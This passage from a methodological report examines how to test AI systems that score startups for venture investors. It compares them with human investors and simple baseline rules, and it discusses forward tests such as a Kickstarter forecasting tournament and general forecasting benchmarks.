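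More than a quarter of the false effects therefore remained after the change of model. In a startup backtest, changing the model would also not correct for settings that happen to suit the companies in the sample. A newer model may have memorized more of those companies' outcomes, so switching to it could replace one source of inflated precision with another.

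## Comparing the scores with human investors and simple rules

Before using a scoring system, a fund will want to know whether it does better than the fund's own investors or a rule that costs nothing to run. Papers on investment scores usually compare the scores with investors' track records. But a track record depends on more than picking companies, so it is a poor measure of how well investors judge companies.

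### What a fair comparison needs

In a fair comparison, the investors and the system choose from the same companies, with the same information, on the same date, and make the same number of picks. The numbers should match because a longer list usually has lower precision. If investors back three companies out of 130, the tester should compare those three with the system's top three, not with a list whose length was chosen to give the system its best result.

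In Bae and colleagues' backtest, the investors and DIALECTIC at least chose from the same watchlists. The investors probably had better information, because they could meet founders and ask for figures that never appear online. The cutoff date may favour DIALECTIC, which could use information up to the announcement of a company's first funding round. Ihlamur and colleagues note that a Series A usually closes one to three months before its announcement. If the same is true of earlier rounds, DIALECTIC had some information that the investors lacked when they decided.

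The choice of companies can also affect the comparison. Bae and colleagues removed watchlist entries marked "Missed Deals", a label they do not define. The comparison leaves out some of the investors' good judgements if the label covers companies a fund wanted but lost, or some of their mistakes if it covers companies the fund noticed too late.

The funds backed six of the 259 companies, and two succeeded, which is far too few to measure the investors' precision. The funds also didn't necessarily expect the other 253 to fail. The Chicago fund that Jang and Kaplan studied recorded why it turned away 7,199 companies without analysing them in depth. It rejected about 69% of them because of their location, industry or early stage, and called only 10% "uninteresting".

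DIALECTIC is meant for early screening, so a better comparison would use the funds' own screening decisions. The Chicago fund analysed 361 early-stage companies in depth, and about 20% of them later raised at least $10 million, roughly twice the share among all the companies it considered. The watchlists in Bae and colleagues' study record how far each company got, from initial review to investment. A tester could compare DIALECTIC's top picks with the companies the funds took beyond the first review. There are probably far more of these than the six human picks.

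VCBench's human figures are the success rates of companies backed by Y Combinator and top-tier venture firms, not of the founders in the benchmark. Chen and colleagues converted these rates to the benchmark's higher base rate. The investors also had more information than the models, because they usually decide after a company's founding and know what it sells.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that investors choose which deals they see, and that competition, reputation and limited time restrict which ones they can join. They write that the comparison "may misrepresent the actual gap in practice". Given these caveats, their conclusion that founder profiles are enough to surpass human experts is much too strong.

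### Access, aims and help

Founders of promising companies can often choose their investors, so a famous investor's record partly reflects which founders chose that investor. In *Human Capital in Venture Capital*, Jackson and Strebulaev (2026) measured the effect of fame. They reconstructed the Midas List, *Forbes* magazine's yearly ranking of 100 venture capitalists, and compared investors who narrowly made the list with those who narrowly missed it.

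Over the next few years, investors who narrowly made the list were about 4% to 8% more likely to have invested in a successful company than those who narrowly missed it. A place on the list is unlikely to improve anyone's judgement, and the investments they already held did no better than before. Jackson and Strebulaev therefore think the main cause was better access to good companies. Their reconstruction predicted the list's US members correctly only about 60% of the time, so the cutoff between making and missing the list is imprecise. A system in a backtest does not need access and can pick any company, including one that would have refused the fund.

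Investors also have aims that a backtest may not measure. By December 2022, Jang and Kaplan could value 89 of the Chicago fund's investments. Of the 19 worth more than three times their cost, six had raised less than $10 million, so a backtest that defined success as raising $10 million would count them as failures. One of the six had raised less than $1 million when it was sold for almost 70 times what the fund had paid. If the fund had invested the same amount in each company, that sale would account for about a quarter of the value of the 89 investments.

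An investor's money and help can also cause the success that the scores are meant to predict. Suppose investors choose at random among companies with a 25% chance of reaching a Series A, and their backing raises that chance to 40%. The investors' precision will be about 40% even though they have no skill at choosing. A system that picks at random from the same companies will have a precision only slightly above 25%, because few of its picks will have had that backing.

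Bae and colleagues call the investor's effect an "unobservable counterfactual". Nobody can observe how the six companies would have done without the funds, or how the other 253 would have done with them. Even with records on 37,000 investment professionals, Jackson and Strebulaev could not separate investors' skill at choosing companies from their skill at helping them.

Jang and Kaplan credit the Chicago fund's results mainly to selection, partly because the fund gave companies little operational help. In addition, 62% of the companies it analysed and turned down still raised at least $1 million in venture funding, so they could get help from other investors. Yet the companies the fund backed were two to four times as likely to raise $10 million or more. Due diligence may also help a company. Jang and Kaplan cite British research linking it to better outcomes, even for companies that were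 then rejected.

### How good are investors at choosing?

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by asking experts to rate companies without investing in them. In *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, 251 experienced entrepreneurs, investors and executives rated 537 ventures from short written summaries. The experts never met the founders, who never learned the ratings, so a high rating could not attract money or help.

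The experts' ratings helped predict which ventures would do better, even after accounting for the facts stated in the summaries, but only in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices. That excludes software, which many of the startups in AI backtests sell. An AI system could rate the same ventures from the same summaries, which would be a much fairer comparison than one with investors' track records. In a tournament on Kickstarter projects, covered in the next section, people and models also judged the same ventures.

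The Chicago fund's records show in more detail what investors get right. The fund scored each company it analysed on its team, market, product and prospects for a sale or further funding. The companies it backed differed most from those it rejected in their team scores, and almost as much in their product scores. But team scores predicted only whether a company would raise at least $1 million, not whether it would raise $10 million or survive. Product scores helped to predict larger rounds.

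Jang and Kaplan estimate that high scores for both product and market nearly doubled a company's chance of raising at least $10 million. That chance was higher than the share of the fund's own investments that raised that much, so a simple rule based on the fund's scores might have beaten its decisions. But they tried several combinations of scores and outcomes and measured them on the same companies they used to fit the estimates, so the rule would need a test on new companies.

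Venture capital returns are concentrated among a few investors as well as a few companies. Jackson and Strebulaev estimate that 5% of US venture investors made about 90% of the profits. This concentration alone is weak evidence of skill, because even if everyone chose at random, a few lucky investors would still own the few companies that produce most of the returns.

Repeated success is better evidence of skill. Investments by people with five earlier successes were about seven percentage points more likely to succeed, a 47% increase on the average rate. Jackson and Strebulaev cite research in which firms with top-quarter funds tended to stay at the top, beating the bottom quarter by over 30 percentage points a year.

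Ewens and Rhodes-Kropf, in *Is the VC Partnership More than the Sum of its Partners?*, followed investors as they moved between firms and estimated that the individual partner matters two to five times as much as the firm in explaining performance. The partner's effect could reflect reputation as well as judgement, because investors take both with them when they change jobs.

Lyonnet and Stern (2025), in *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices*, used machine predictions to look for investors' mistakes in French administrative data on companies with and without venture backing. They found that investors backed some companies that were predictably poor and passed on others that were predictably good. Founders who were male, had attended elite schools or lived in Paris succeeded more often, but investors gave these traits more weight than the results justified.

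The researcher Diag Davenport reached a harsher conclusion about investments in more than 16,000 startups. About half were predictably worse than readily available alternatives, according to his abstract, which is quoted in *Are some VC investments predictably bad?* (2022) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. He puts the cost at 10 percentage points of return, or over $900 million. In Chicago Booth's *How Startup Investors Could Back More Winners*, Davenport says investors tell him that no algorithm could detect the passion in a founder's eyes. He considers this overconfidence and says good returns make it harder for investors to notice.

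Jang and Kaplan object that Davenport's data came from PitchBook, which describes companies as they are now, not as they were when investors decided. If so, look-ahead bias may have made bad investments seem more predictable than they were. They also point out that Lyonnet and Stern do not know which companies the investors considered, and so may fault investors for passing on companies they never saw.

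All three studies still suggest that investors give too much weight to founders. DIALECTIC shows little sign of the same bias. Facts about the team make up 20.5% of the facts cited in its arguments and 20.2% of the facts available. Bae and colleagues see a parallel with investors' emphasis on teams, but the difference is only 0.3 percentage points. Citation counts also don't measure how strongly a fact affects an argument's grade.

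### Rules simpler than a language model

Simple rules are easier to compare with a system than investors are, because a tester can apply them to the same companies. In *When Career Data Runs Out*, Ihlamur (2026) used VCBench to test the rule of picking every founder who had previously sold a company or taken one public. On a validation set of 900 founders, this rule had an F0.5 of 0.289. A statistical model with 28 features scored 0.303, after more than 120 experiments and an automated search over 200 settings. A language model given the written profiles and no examples scored 0.127.

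The rule looks almost as good as the tuned model, but the counts behind these scores suggest that this was luck. The table lists those counts, calculated from the published figures.

| | Successes / picks | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-exit rule, training set | 26 / 106 | 25% | 8% | 0.17 |
| Prior-exit rule, validation set | 13 / 36 | 36% | 16% | 0.29 |
| 28-feature model, validation set | 18 / 54 | 33% | 22% | 0.30 |
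| 28-feature model, private test set | 73 / 224 | 33% | 18% | 0.28 |

The rule's F0.5 is about 0.20 on the training and validation sets combined. The tuned model averaged 0.25 in cross-validation and did about as well on the private test, so its real advantage over the rule is probably larger than the validation scores suggest. GPT-4o scored 0.251 on the whole benchmark, below the rule's validation score but above the rule's score on all the public data. A baseline can benefit from luck as much as a system can, so testers should measure both on as many successes as possible.

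Ihlamur also had a language model, Claude Haiku, read each founder's written profile and extract nine more features, such as depth of expertise. Adding them changed the average F0.5 in cross-validation from 0.2539 to 0.2534. VCBench's written profiles are generated from the same education and job records that the statistical model already used, so the profiles contained no new information.

Text can help when it contains information that the other data do not. In *A Fused Large Language Model for Predicting Startup Success*, Maarouf, Feuerriegel and Pröllochs (2024) predicted success for 20,172 companies on Crunchbase. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes classified correctly and the share of failures classified correctly. Random guessing scores 50%. A model using basic facts such as age and industry scored 72.0%, and adding the companies' descriptions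 of themselves raised the score to 74.3%.

Ihlamur and colleagues compared logistic regression, the simple baseline on PHBench, with three Gemini models on the validation set, which has 53 successes.

| Model | Average precision | 95% interval | Successes in the top 50 | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.044 | 0.025 to 0.095 | 5 | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.034 | 0.017 to 0.074 | 6 | 71.3% |
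| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.023 | 0.014 to 0.045 | 2 | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.022 | 0.013 to 0.040 | 3 | 69.7% |

Logistic regression had the highest average precision, but its interval overlaps all the others. Ihlamur and colleagues state that every Gemini model also had a lower F0.5 than logistic regression, but Gemini 3 Flash scored slightly higher, with 0.129 against 0.127. The evidence for a difference is stronger in the last column, where a gap as large as the one between logistic regression and Gemini 3 Flash would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, even if the two results were independent.

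That result does not show that logistic regression makes better use of the same information, because the regression had learned from 372 past successes using dozens of features, while the Gemini models received 11 rounded figures per launch and no examples.

Maarouf, Bakiaj and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predicting Startup Success Using Large Language Models*, compared a language model with ordinary statistical models given the same examples. For each of 4,034 young US companies, they selected up to 50 similar companies with known outcomes, half of them successes. They put these examples in the language model's prompt and trained the statistical models on them. The language model had a balanced accuracy of 71.3%, compared with 63.1% for the statistical models. With randomly chosen examples, its balanced accuracy was 69.6%.

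This is a fair test of which method learns more from 50 companies. But a fund choosing a tool could train a statistical model on every company it has data for, so a test to guide that choice should let each method use all the fund's data.

### What the arguments have to beat

The most informative baseline for a system like DIALECTIC is the single prompt described earlier, which had comparable precision without any arguments. Bae and colleagues' prompt asked the model whether it would invest, so a prompt asking whether the company would raise a Series A, the outcome being tested, might do better.

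The tester should also compare the methods on the same number of picks. If the single prompt selects 30 of the 130 test companies, the tester should take DIALECTIC's top 30. If 20 companies are on both lists, only the other 10 on each list can show which method is better. If four of DIALECTIC's 10 succeed and two of the prompt's 10 do, a result at least that favourable to DIALECTIC would arise by chance about 31% of the time. Telling apart two methods that mostly agree therefore takes a very large test.

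The comparison should also account for how much computation each method uses. DIALECTIC criticises, grades and rewrites 10 arguments over two rounds, which takes about 60 calls to the model if each step is a separate call. A baseline could use the same number of calls to ask the direct question 60 times, with the temperature set high enough for answers to vary, and rank companies by the number of yes answers.

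### When higher precision means lower returns

Precision counts every success equally, but a fund's returns depend on how large the successes are. Suppose two systems each pick 50 companies, a fund invests $1 million in every pick, and failures return nothing.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Picks that return 5 times the stake | 8 | 3 |
| Picks that return 100 times the stake | 0 | 1 |
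| Precision | 16% | 8% |
| Money invested | $50 million | $50 million |
| Money returned | $40 million | $115 million |

System A has twice the precision of system B, but its picks lose a fifth of the money invested, while B's more than double it. A may have learned to identify companies that reliably raise another round, while B selects more risky companies that could become very large.

Ranking the systems by returns alone would be a mistake, however, because B's advantage comes from one company. Without it, B would have lost 70% of the money. One such company in 50 picks is compatible with a true rate from 0.05% to 10.6%. If B's other successes continued at the same rate, 0.7% of its picks would need to return 100 times the stake for the fund to break even. Because 0.7% falls within that range, the test cannot show whether B is profitable.

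A fund cares about returns, but a test measures them even less reliably than it measures precision. A tester can report precision at several levels of success, such as any further round, $10 million raised and $50 million raised, and list the largest successes that each system missed. Maarouf, Feuerriegel and Pröllochs calculate that their 2.3-point gain in balanced accuracy would raise the return on investment by 40.6 percentage points. Such an estimate depends heavily on the returns assigned to the successes, because balanced accuracy does not measure their size.

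### Choosing the cutoff

The best cutoff depends on what a missed success costs compared with a wasted review or a bad investment. Suppose a review takes $1,000 of staff time. If the company is a future success, there is a one-in-ten chance that the fund recognises it, the founders accept the fund's money and the fund makes $1 million. Reviewing a future success is then worth $100,000 on average. Leaving aside losses on failures that the review lets through, a review is worthwhile if:

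chance of success > $1,000 ÷ $100,000 = 1%

With a base rate of 2%, even a company chosen at random would be worth reviewing. The system would mainly serve to remove companies with almost no chance of success, and it should have very high recall.

The cutoff for investing is much higher. A deal that pays ten times the stake or nothing needs a chance of success above 10% to make money on average. A fund can use the same probabilities at both stages, but it needs a different cutoff for each.

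Developers who choose a cutoff by maximising F0.5 are making a decision about these costs without stating it. Another pick raises the expected F0.5 only if:

chance of success > current F0.5 ÷ 1.25

PHBench's best model had an F0.5 of 0.097 on the test set, which implies a probability cutoff of about 7.8%. A launch with a 7% chance of a Series A would fall below this cutoff, even though its chance would be nine times that of the average launch. With the review costs above, a fund should still look at it.

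The choice between precision and recall matters less when a fund can review only a fixed number of companies. If two systems each pick 50 companies from the same list, the one with more successes has both higher precision and higher recall, so the fund can compare the systems by counting successes.

Missing a company also matters less if the fund will get another chance to invest in it. The Chicago fund's records give some support to Ihlamur and colleagues' argument that funds can find missed companies another way. Other investors referred 17% of the deals whose source Jang and Kaplan could identify, but 44% of the deals the fund analysed in depth. A company that another investor is likely to recommend may therefore come back after a system rejects it. A founder without those connections may not be considered again, so recall matters most for companies that reach the fund only through its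 own search or an unsolicited email.

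## Testing on ventures whose outcomes are still unknown

A forward test avoids the problem of memorized outcomes because the system makes its forecasts before the outcomes exist. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, ran one on Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money to fund new products. Models and people judged the same projects from the same summaries.

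### Thirty projects on Kickstarter

The researchers chose 30 US technology projects that were still raising money and had launched after every model's training data ended. GPT-5 turned each project's page into an anonymous summary of about 500 words that left out the amount raised so far. Between 31 October and 2 November 2025, 19 language models compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order, making 870 comparisons per model. Each time, the model wrote a short analysis and predicted which project would raise more money. The number of wins determined each project's rank.

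The researchers also recruited 346 managers online, had each compare three pairs of projects, and combined the answers into a single ranking. Three current or recent MBA students with backgrounds in fields such as venture capital and consulting ranked all 30 projects from printed summaries, on camera and without digital help. The researchers placed all the forecasts in a public archive before the outcomes were known.

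| | Rank correlation with funds raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 78% |
| Average of the 19 models | 0.51 | not given |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest of the three investors | 0.04 | 52% |

A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted and actual orders match exactly, and random rankings average 0. Several leading models exceeded 0.60, but 30 projects give only a rough estimate. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval is about 0.3 to 0.8 for a correlation of 0.60, 0.5 to 0.9 for Gemini's 0.74, and 0.1 to 0.7 for the best investor's 0.45.

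Those intervals overlap, but all the rankings cover the same projects, so a paired comparison is more sensitive. Csaszar and colleagues use 90% intervals. Gemini's lead of 0.29 over the best investor is statistically significant at that level (p = 0.063) but not at the usual 95% level. Its lead of 0.55 over the managers is significant at both levels (p = 0.001).

Gemini was the best of 19 models, so some of its 0.74 correlation is probably luck. The researchers repeated the test with the models alone on 26 later projects. Gemini's correlation fell to about 0.63, and a version of GPT-5 set to reason for longer reached about 0.69. The later projects were also harder to rank because many raised almost nothing. The leading models' success was therefore not just chance in one sample, though the human results still rest on 30 projects and three investors. In *AI outperformed humans in a prediction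 tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026), Csaszar points out that, unlike chess, this kind of forecasting has no recognised human champion to compare a model with.

### Gadgets, apps and two large successes

The study did not include a simple rule as a baseline, but its published list of projects allows a test of one. The rule ranks every project in Kickstarter's app, web and software categories below every project in the other categories, which are mostly for physical products. In the first sample, it correctly orders 192 of the 221 pairs with one project from each group. Its rank correlation with funds raised in that sample is about 0.63, higher than that of any human ranking or the average model. In the second sample, the correlation is about 0.58.

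Anyone proposing this rule now has the benefit of hindsight, but a regular Kickstarter user might well have guessed it. Much of the models' success may therefore come from predicting that gadgets raise more than apps. The pattern is real, but it would not help a fund choose between two software companies. The researchers could check how much the models relied on it by measuring how well each one ranked projects within each group.

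Csaszar and colleagues also measured how much money each forecaster's top five projects raised, as a share of what the true top five raised. Twelve of the rankings, including the managers' combined ranking, scored above 83%, and all the others, including the three investors', scored below 50%. This measure depends almost entirely on two projects, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, which together raised 69% of all the money. Forecasters who ranked both in their top five scored at least 78%, while those who missed either could score no more than about two-thirds. Even a well-designed forward test can depend on very few successes.

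The design rules out memorized outcomes, but the summaries could still have hinted at how a campaign was going. GPT-5 wrote them from Kickstarter pages, which normally show how much a project has raised, and every campaign had been open for at least 16 days when the forecasting began. GPT-5 was told to leave such figures out, but they could still have influenced its wording.

The test is also only loosely related to venture investing. The campaigns ended within a month of the forecasts, and success was common, with 11 of the 30 projects reaching their funding goal. Raising money from future customers is different from earning a return for shareholders. The models only chose between pairs, so the test cannot show whether they would give calibrated probabilities.

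### Designing a forward test for a fund

A fund can run its own forward test on the companies it already considers:

1. Fix the population. The fund decides which companies count, for example every company that sends it a pitch, and which date counts as the decision date. It can then not drop awkward cases later.
2. Freeze the system. This covers the exact model version, the prompts, the search tools, the conversion from scores to probabilities and the cutoff for picks. The fund should also save what the model read. At the first screening stage, Tang and Carson's DealsFlow stores the scores, the model's name and a list of sources, but not the full prompt or the text of the web pages, which may change later.
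3. Record a probability for every company, including those that the fund is about to reject.
4. Timestamp the forecasts with an outside party. A fund that wants to keep them private can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. Any later change to the file would produce a different code.
5. Name the outcomes and deadlines, for example a Series A within 18 months and a sale or stock-market listing above a stated value within ten years.
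6. Size the test by the number of successes to expect, using a cautious base rate.
7. Follow every company until the deadline, including the rejected ones. The fund in Tang and Carson's study has no outcomes for the applications it rejected, so their backtest could not count the good companies that DealsFlow would have missed.

The partners should preferably not see the scores during the test, because backing the high-scoring companies could itself help them succeed.

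### Five hundred companies a year

Suppose a fund considers 500 new companies a year, of which 2% eventually succeed. The system picks 25 a year, and its true precision is 8%. The table shows the expected results after one, three and five years of intake, with exact 95% intervals for precision. The last two columns give the years from the start of the test until the last company reaches its deadline.

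| Years of intake | Companies | Eventual successes | Successful picks | Interval for precision | Wait with an 18-month deadline | Wait with a 10-year deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 10 | 2 of 25 | 1% to 26% | 2.5 years | 11 years |
| 3 | 1,500 | 30 | 6 of 75 | 3% to 17% | 4.5 years | 13 years |
| 5 | 2,500 | 50 | 10 of 125 | 4% to 14% | 6.5 years | 15 years |

The first year's companies would provide little evidence. Random picks would include two or more successes about 9% of the time, and the number of successes among all 500 companies could easily range from 4 to 17. Six successes among 75 picks over three years would be good evidence that the system beats random picking, because random picks would do that well less than 1% of the time. But even five years of intake would include only half of the 100 successes that medical researchers recommend as a minimum for checking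 calibration.

The table uses the same base rate for both deadlines to keep the example simple. In practice, a Series A is usually more common than a large exit, so a test of exits would have fewer successes and take longer.

### The model will be out of date

Meaningful outcomes such as exits take seven to ten years, according to Benhenda, while the leading models change within months. The Kickstarter tournament in autumn 2025 used models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the World Cup the following summer, *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and a version of Grok. By October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, was testing GPT-6 Astra.

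A fund that had started a ten-year test with Gemini 2.5 Pro in November 2025 would have its first full year of results in late 2036. By then it would know how well Gemini 2.5 Pro had picked companies, but it would probably be using a different model.

A fund can keep the same model for longer if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it, but it would probably have to accept a weaker model. First Proof's reviewers found that a system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from 2026, was generally less capable at mathematics than the leading model of December 2025, though this may not hold for forecasting.

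### Early milestones as substitutes

A fund can test its scores sooner by checking them against an early milestone, such as raising a Series A within 18 months, which Ihlamur and colleagues use. Benhenda compares this to medical trials that measure a biomarker instead of waiting to see how long patients live. The substitute works only if doing better on the milestone also means doing better on the final outcome.

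If every large success first raises a Series A, then:

chance of a large success = chance of a Series A × chance of a large success after a Series A

Suppose 10% of companies raise a Series A and a fifth of those become large successes, so the base rate for large successes is 2%. If 40% of a system's picks raise a Series A, its lift for that outcome is 4. If a fifth of the picks that raise a Series A then become large successes, the system's precision for large successes is 8% and its lift is still 4. But the system may pick companies that raise money easily and rarely grow large. If only one in 20 of its Series A companies becomes a large success, its precision for large successes is 2%, the same as random picking.

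An 18-month test measures only the first of the two chances. A tester can estimate the second from older companies by comparing how those with high and low scores did after their Series A. A score that predicts an early milestone may not predict a later one, as with the Chicago fund's team scores.

Failures also tend to become visible before large successes do. Tang and Carson's data show this for one British fund:

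| Years since investment | Investments | Written off | Worth more than twice their cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | 73 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 to 3 | 28 | 14% | 0% |
| 3 to 5 | 93 | 30% | 8% |
| 5 or more | 49 | 31% | 31% |

The rows describe different companies, and many of the values are the fund manager's own estimates. Still, the pattern suggests that a four-year test could show whether a system avoids failures but would miss most of the large successes.

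Very early milestones can also favour certain kinds of company. For example, Benhenda's forecast based on Google mentions missed startups that sold to other businesses in narrow markets and had little web presence. He plans to use older Y Combinator batches to learn which early signs correlate with long-term outcomes.

### Pooling funds and testing a procedure

Several funds could run the same test together. Ten funds that each consider 500 different companies a year would have about 100 successes per year of intake, compared with 10 for a single fund. Pooling would also make it easier to follow rejected companies, since one fund may reject a company that another backs. The funds would have to agree on outcomes and deadlines, and count each company only once even if several considered it. In any one year they would all be investing in the same market, so testing ten funds over one year cannot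 replace testing one fund over several years.

A fund can deal with model turnover by testing a fixed procedure instead of a single model. For example, it could decide in advance to switch every January to the model that leads a named benchmark, keep the same prompts, and refit the conversion from scores to probabilities by the same method. After five years, the results would measure how well the procedure had worked on average. They would apply to the newest model only if it judged startups at least as well as its predecessors.

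The Kickstarter results show that this is not guaranteed. The Claude models ranked near the bottom despite high scores on common benchmarks, and the smallest of three Gemma models outperformed the largest. Across the 19 models, scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, explained about a third of the variation in rank correlation. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of academic knowledge, explained only 4%. A fund should therefore run the old and new models side by side on the same companies for a while. If their forecasts differ widely, the old model's record is weak evidence of how well the new one will perform.

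### What general forecasting can add

Forecasting benchmarks give results much faster because their questions resolve within days or months. By late 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate on these questions as the best human forecasters.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model then available and 0.081 for the superforecasters, and projected that models would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast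 on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges this and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports more recent human forecasts from Metaculus. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually.

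These results make it more plausible that a language model can forecast startup outcomes, but a fund can't use them to estimate what precision to expect. The Metaculus tournament in spring 2026, for example, had 297 scored questions, all of which resolved by May. A startup test has a much longer horizon, far fewer successes and less public information about each case.

Startups also usually lack a market price for a model to start from. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined ForecastBench's market questions, which give forecasters the current market price. As of August 2026, none of the 527 forecasters had clearly beaten that price after allowing for the number of tests. A model can therefore do well on such questions by staying close to the price, which it could not do for a seed-stage company.

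In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers AI at least equal to top humans on traditional forecasting questions and argues that researchers now need to learn how its accuracy declines on other kinds. A fund's own forward test would measure that decline for startups. Until the test produces results, the fund can use general benchmarks to decide which models to try, but it has little besides backtests and early milestones for estimating precision.
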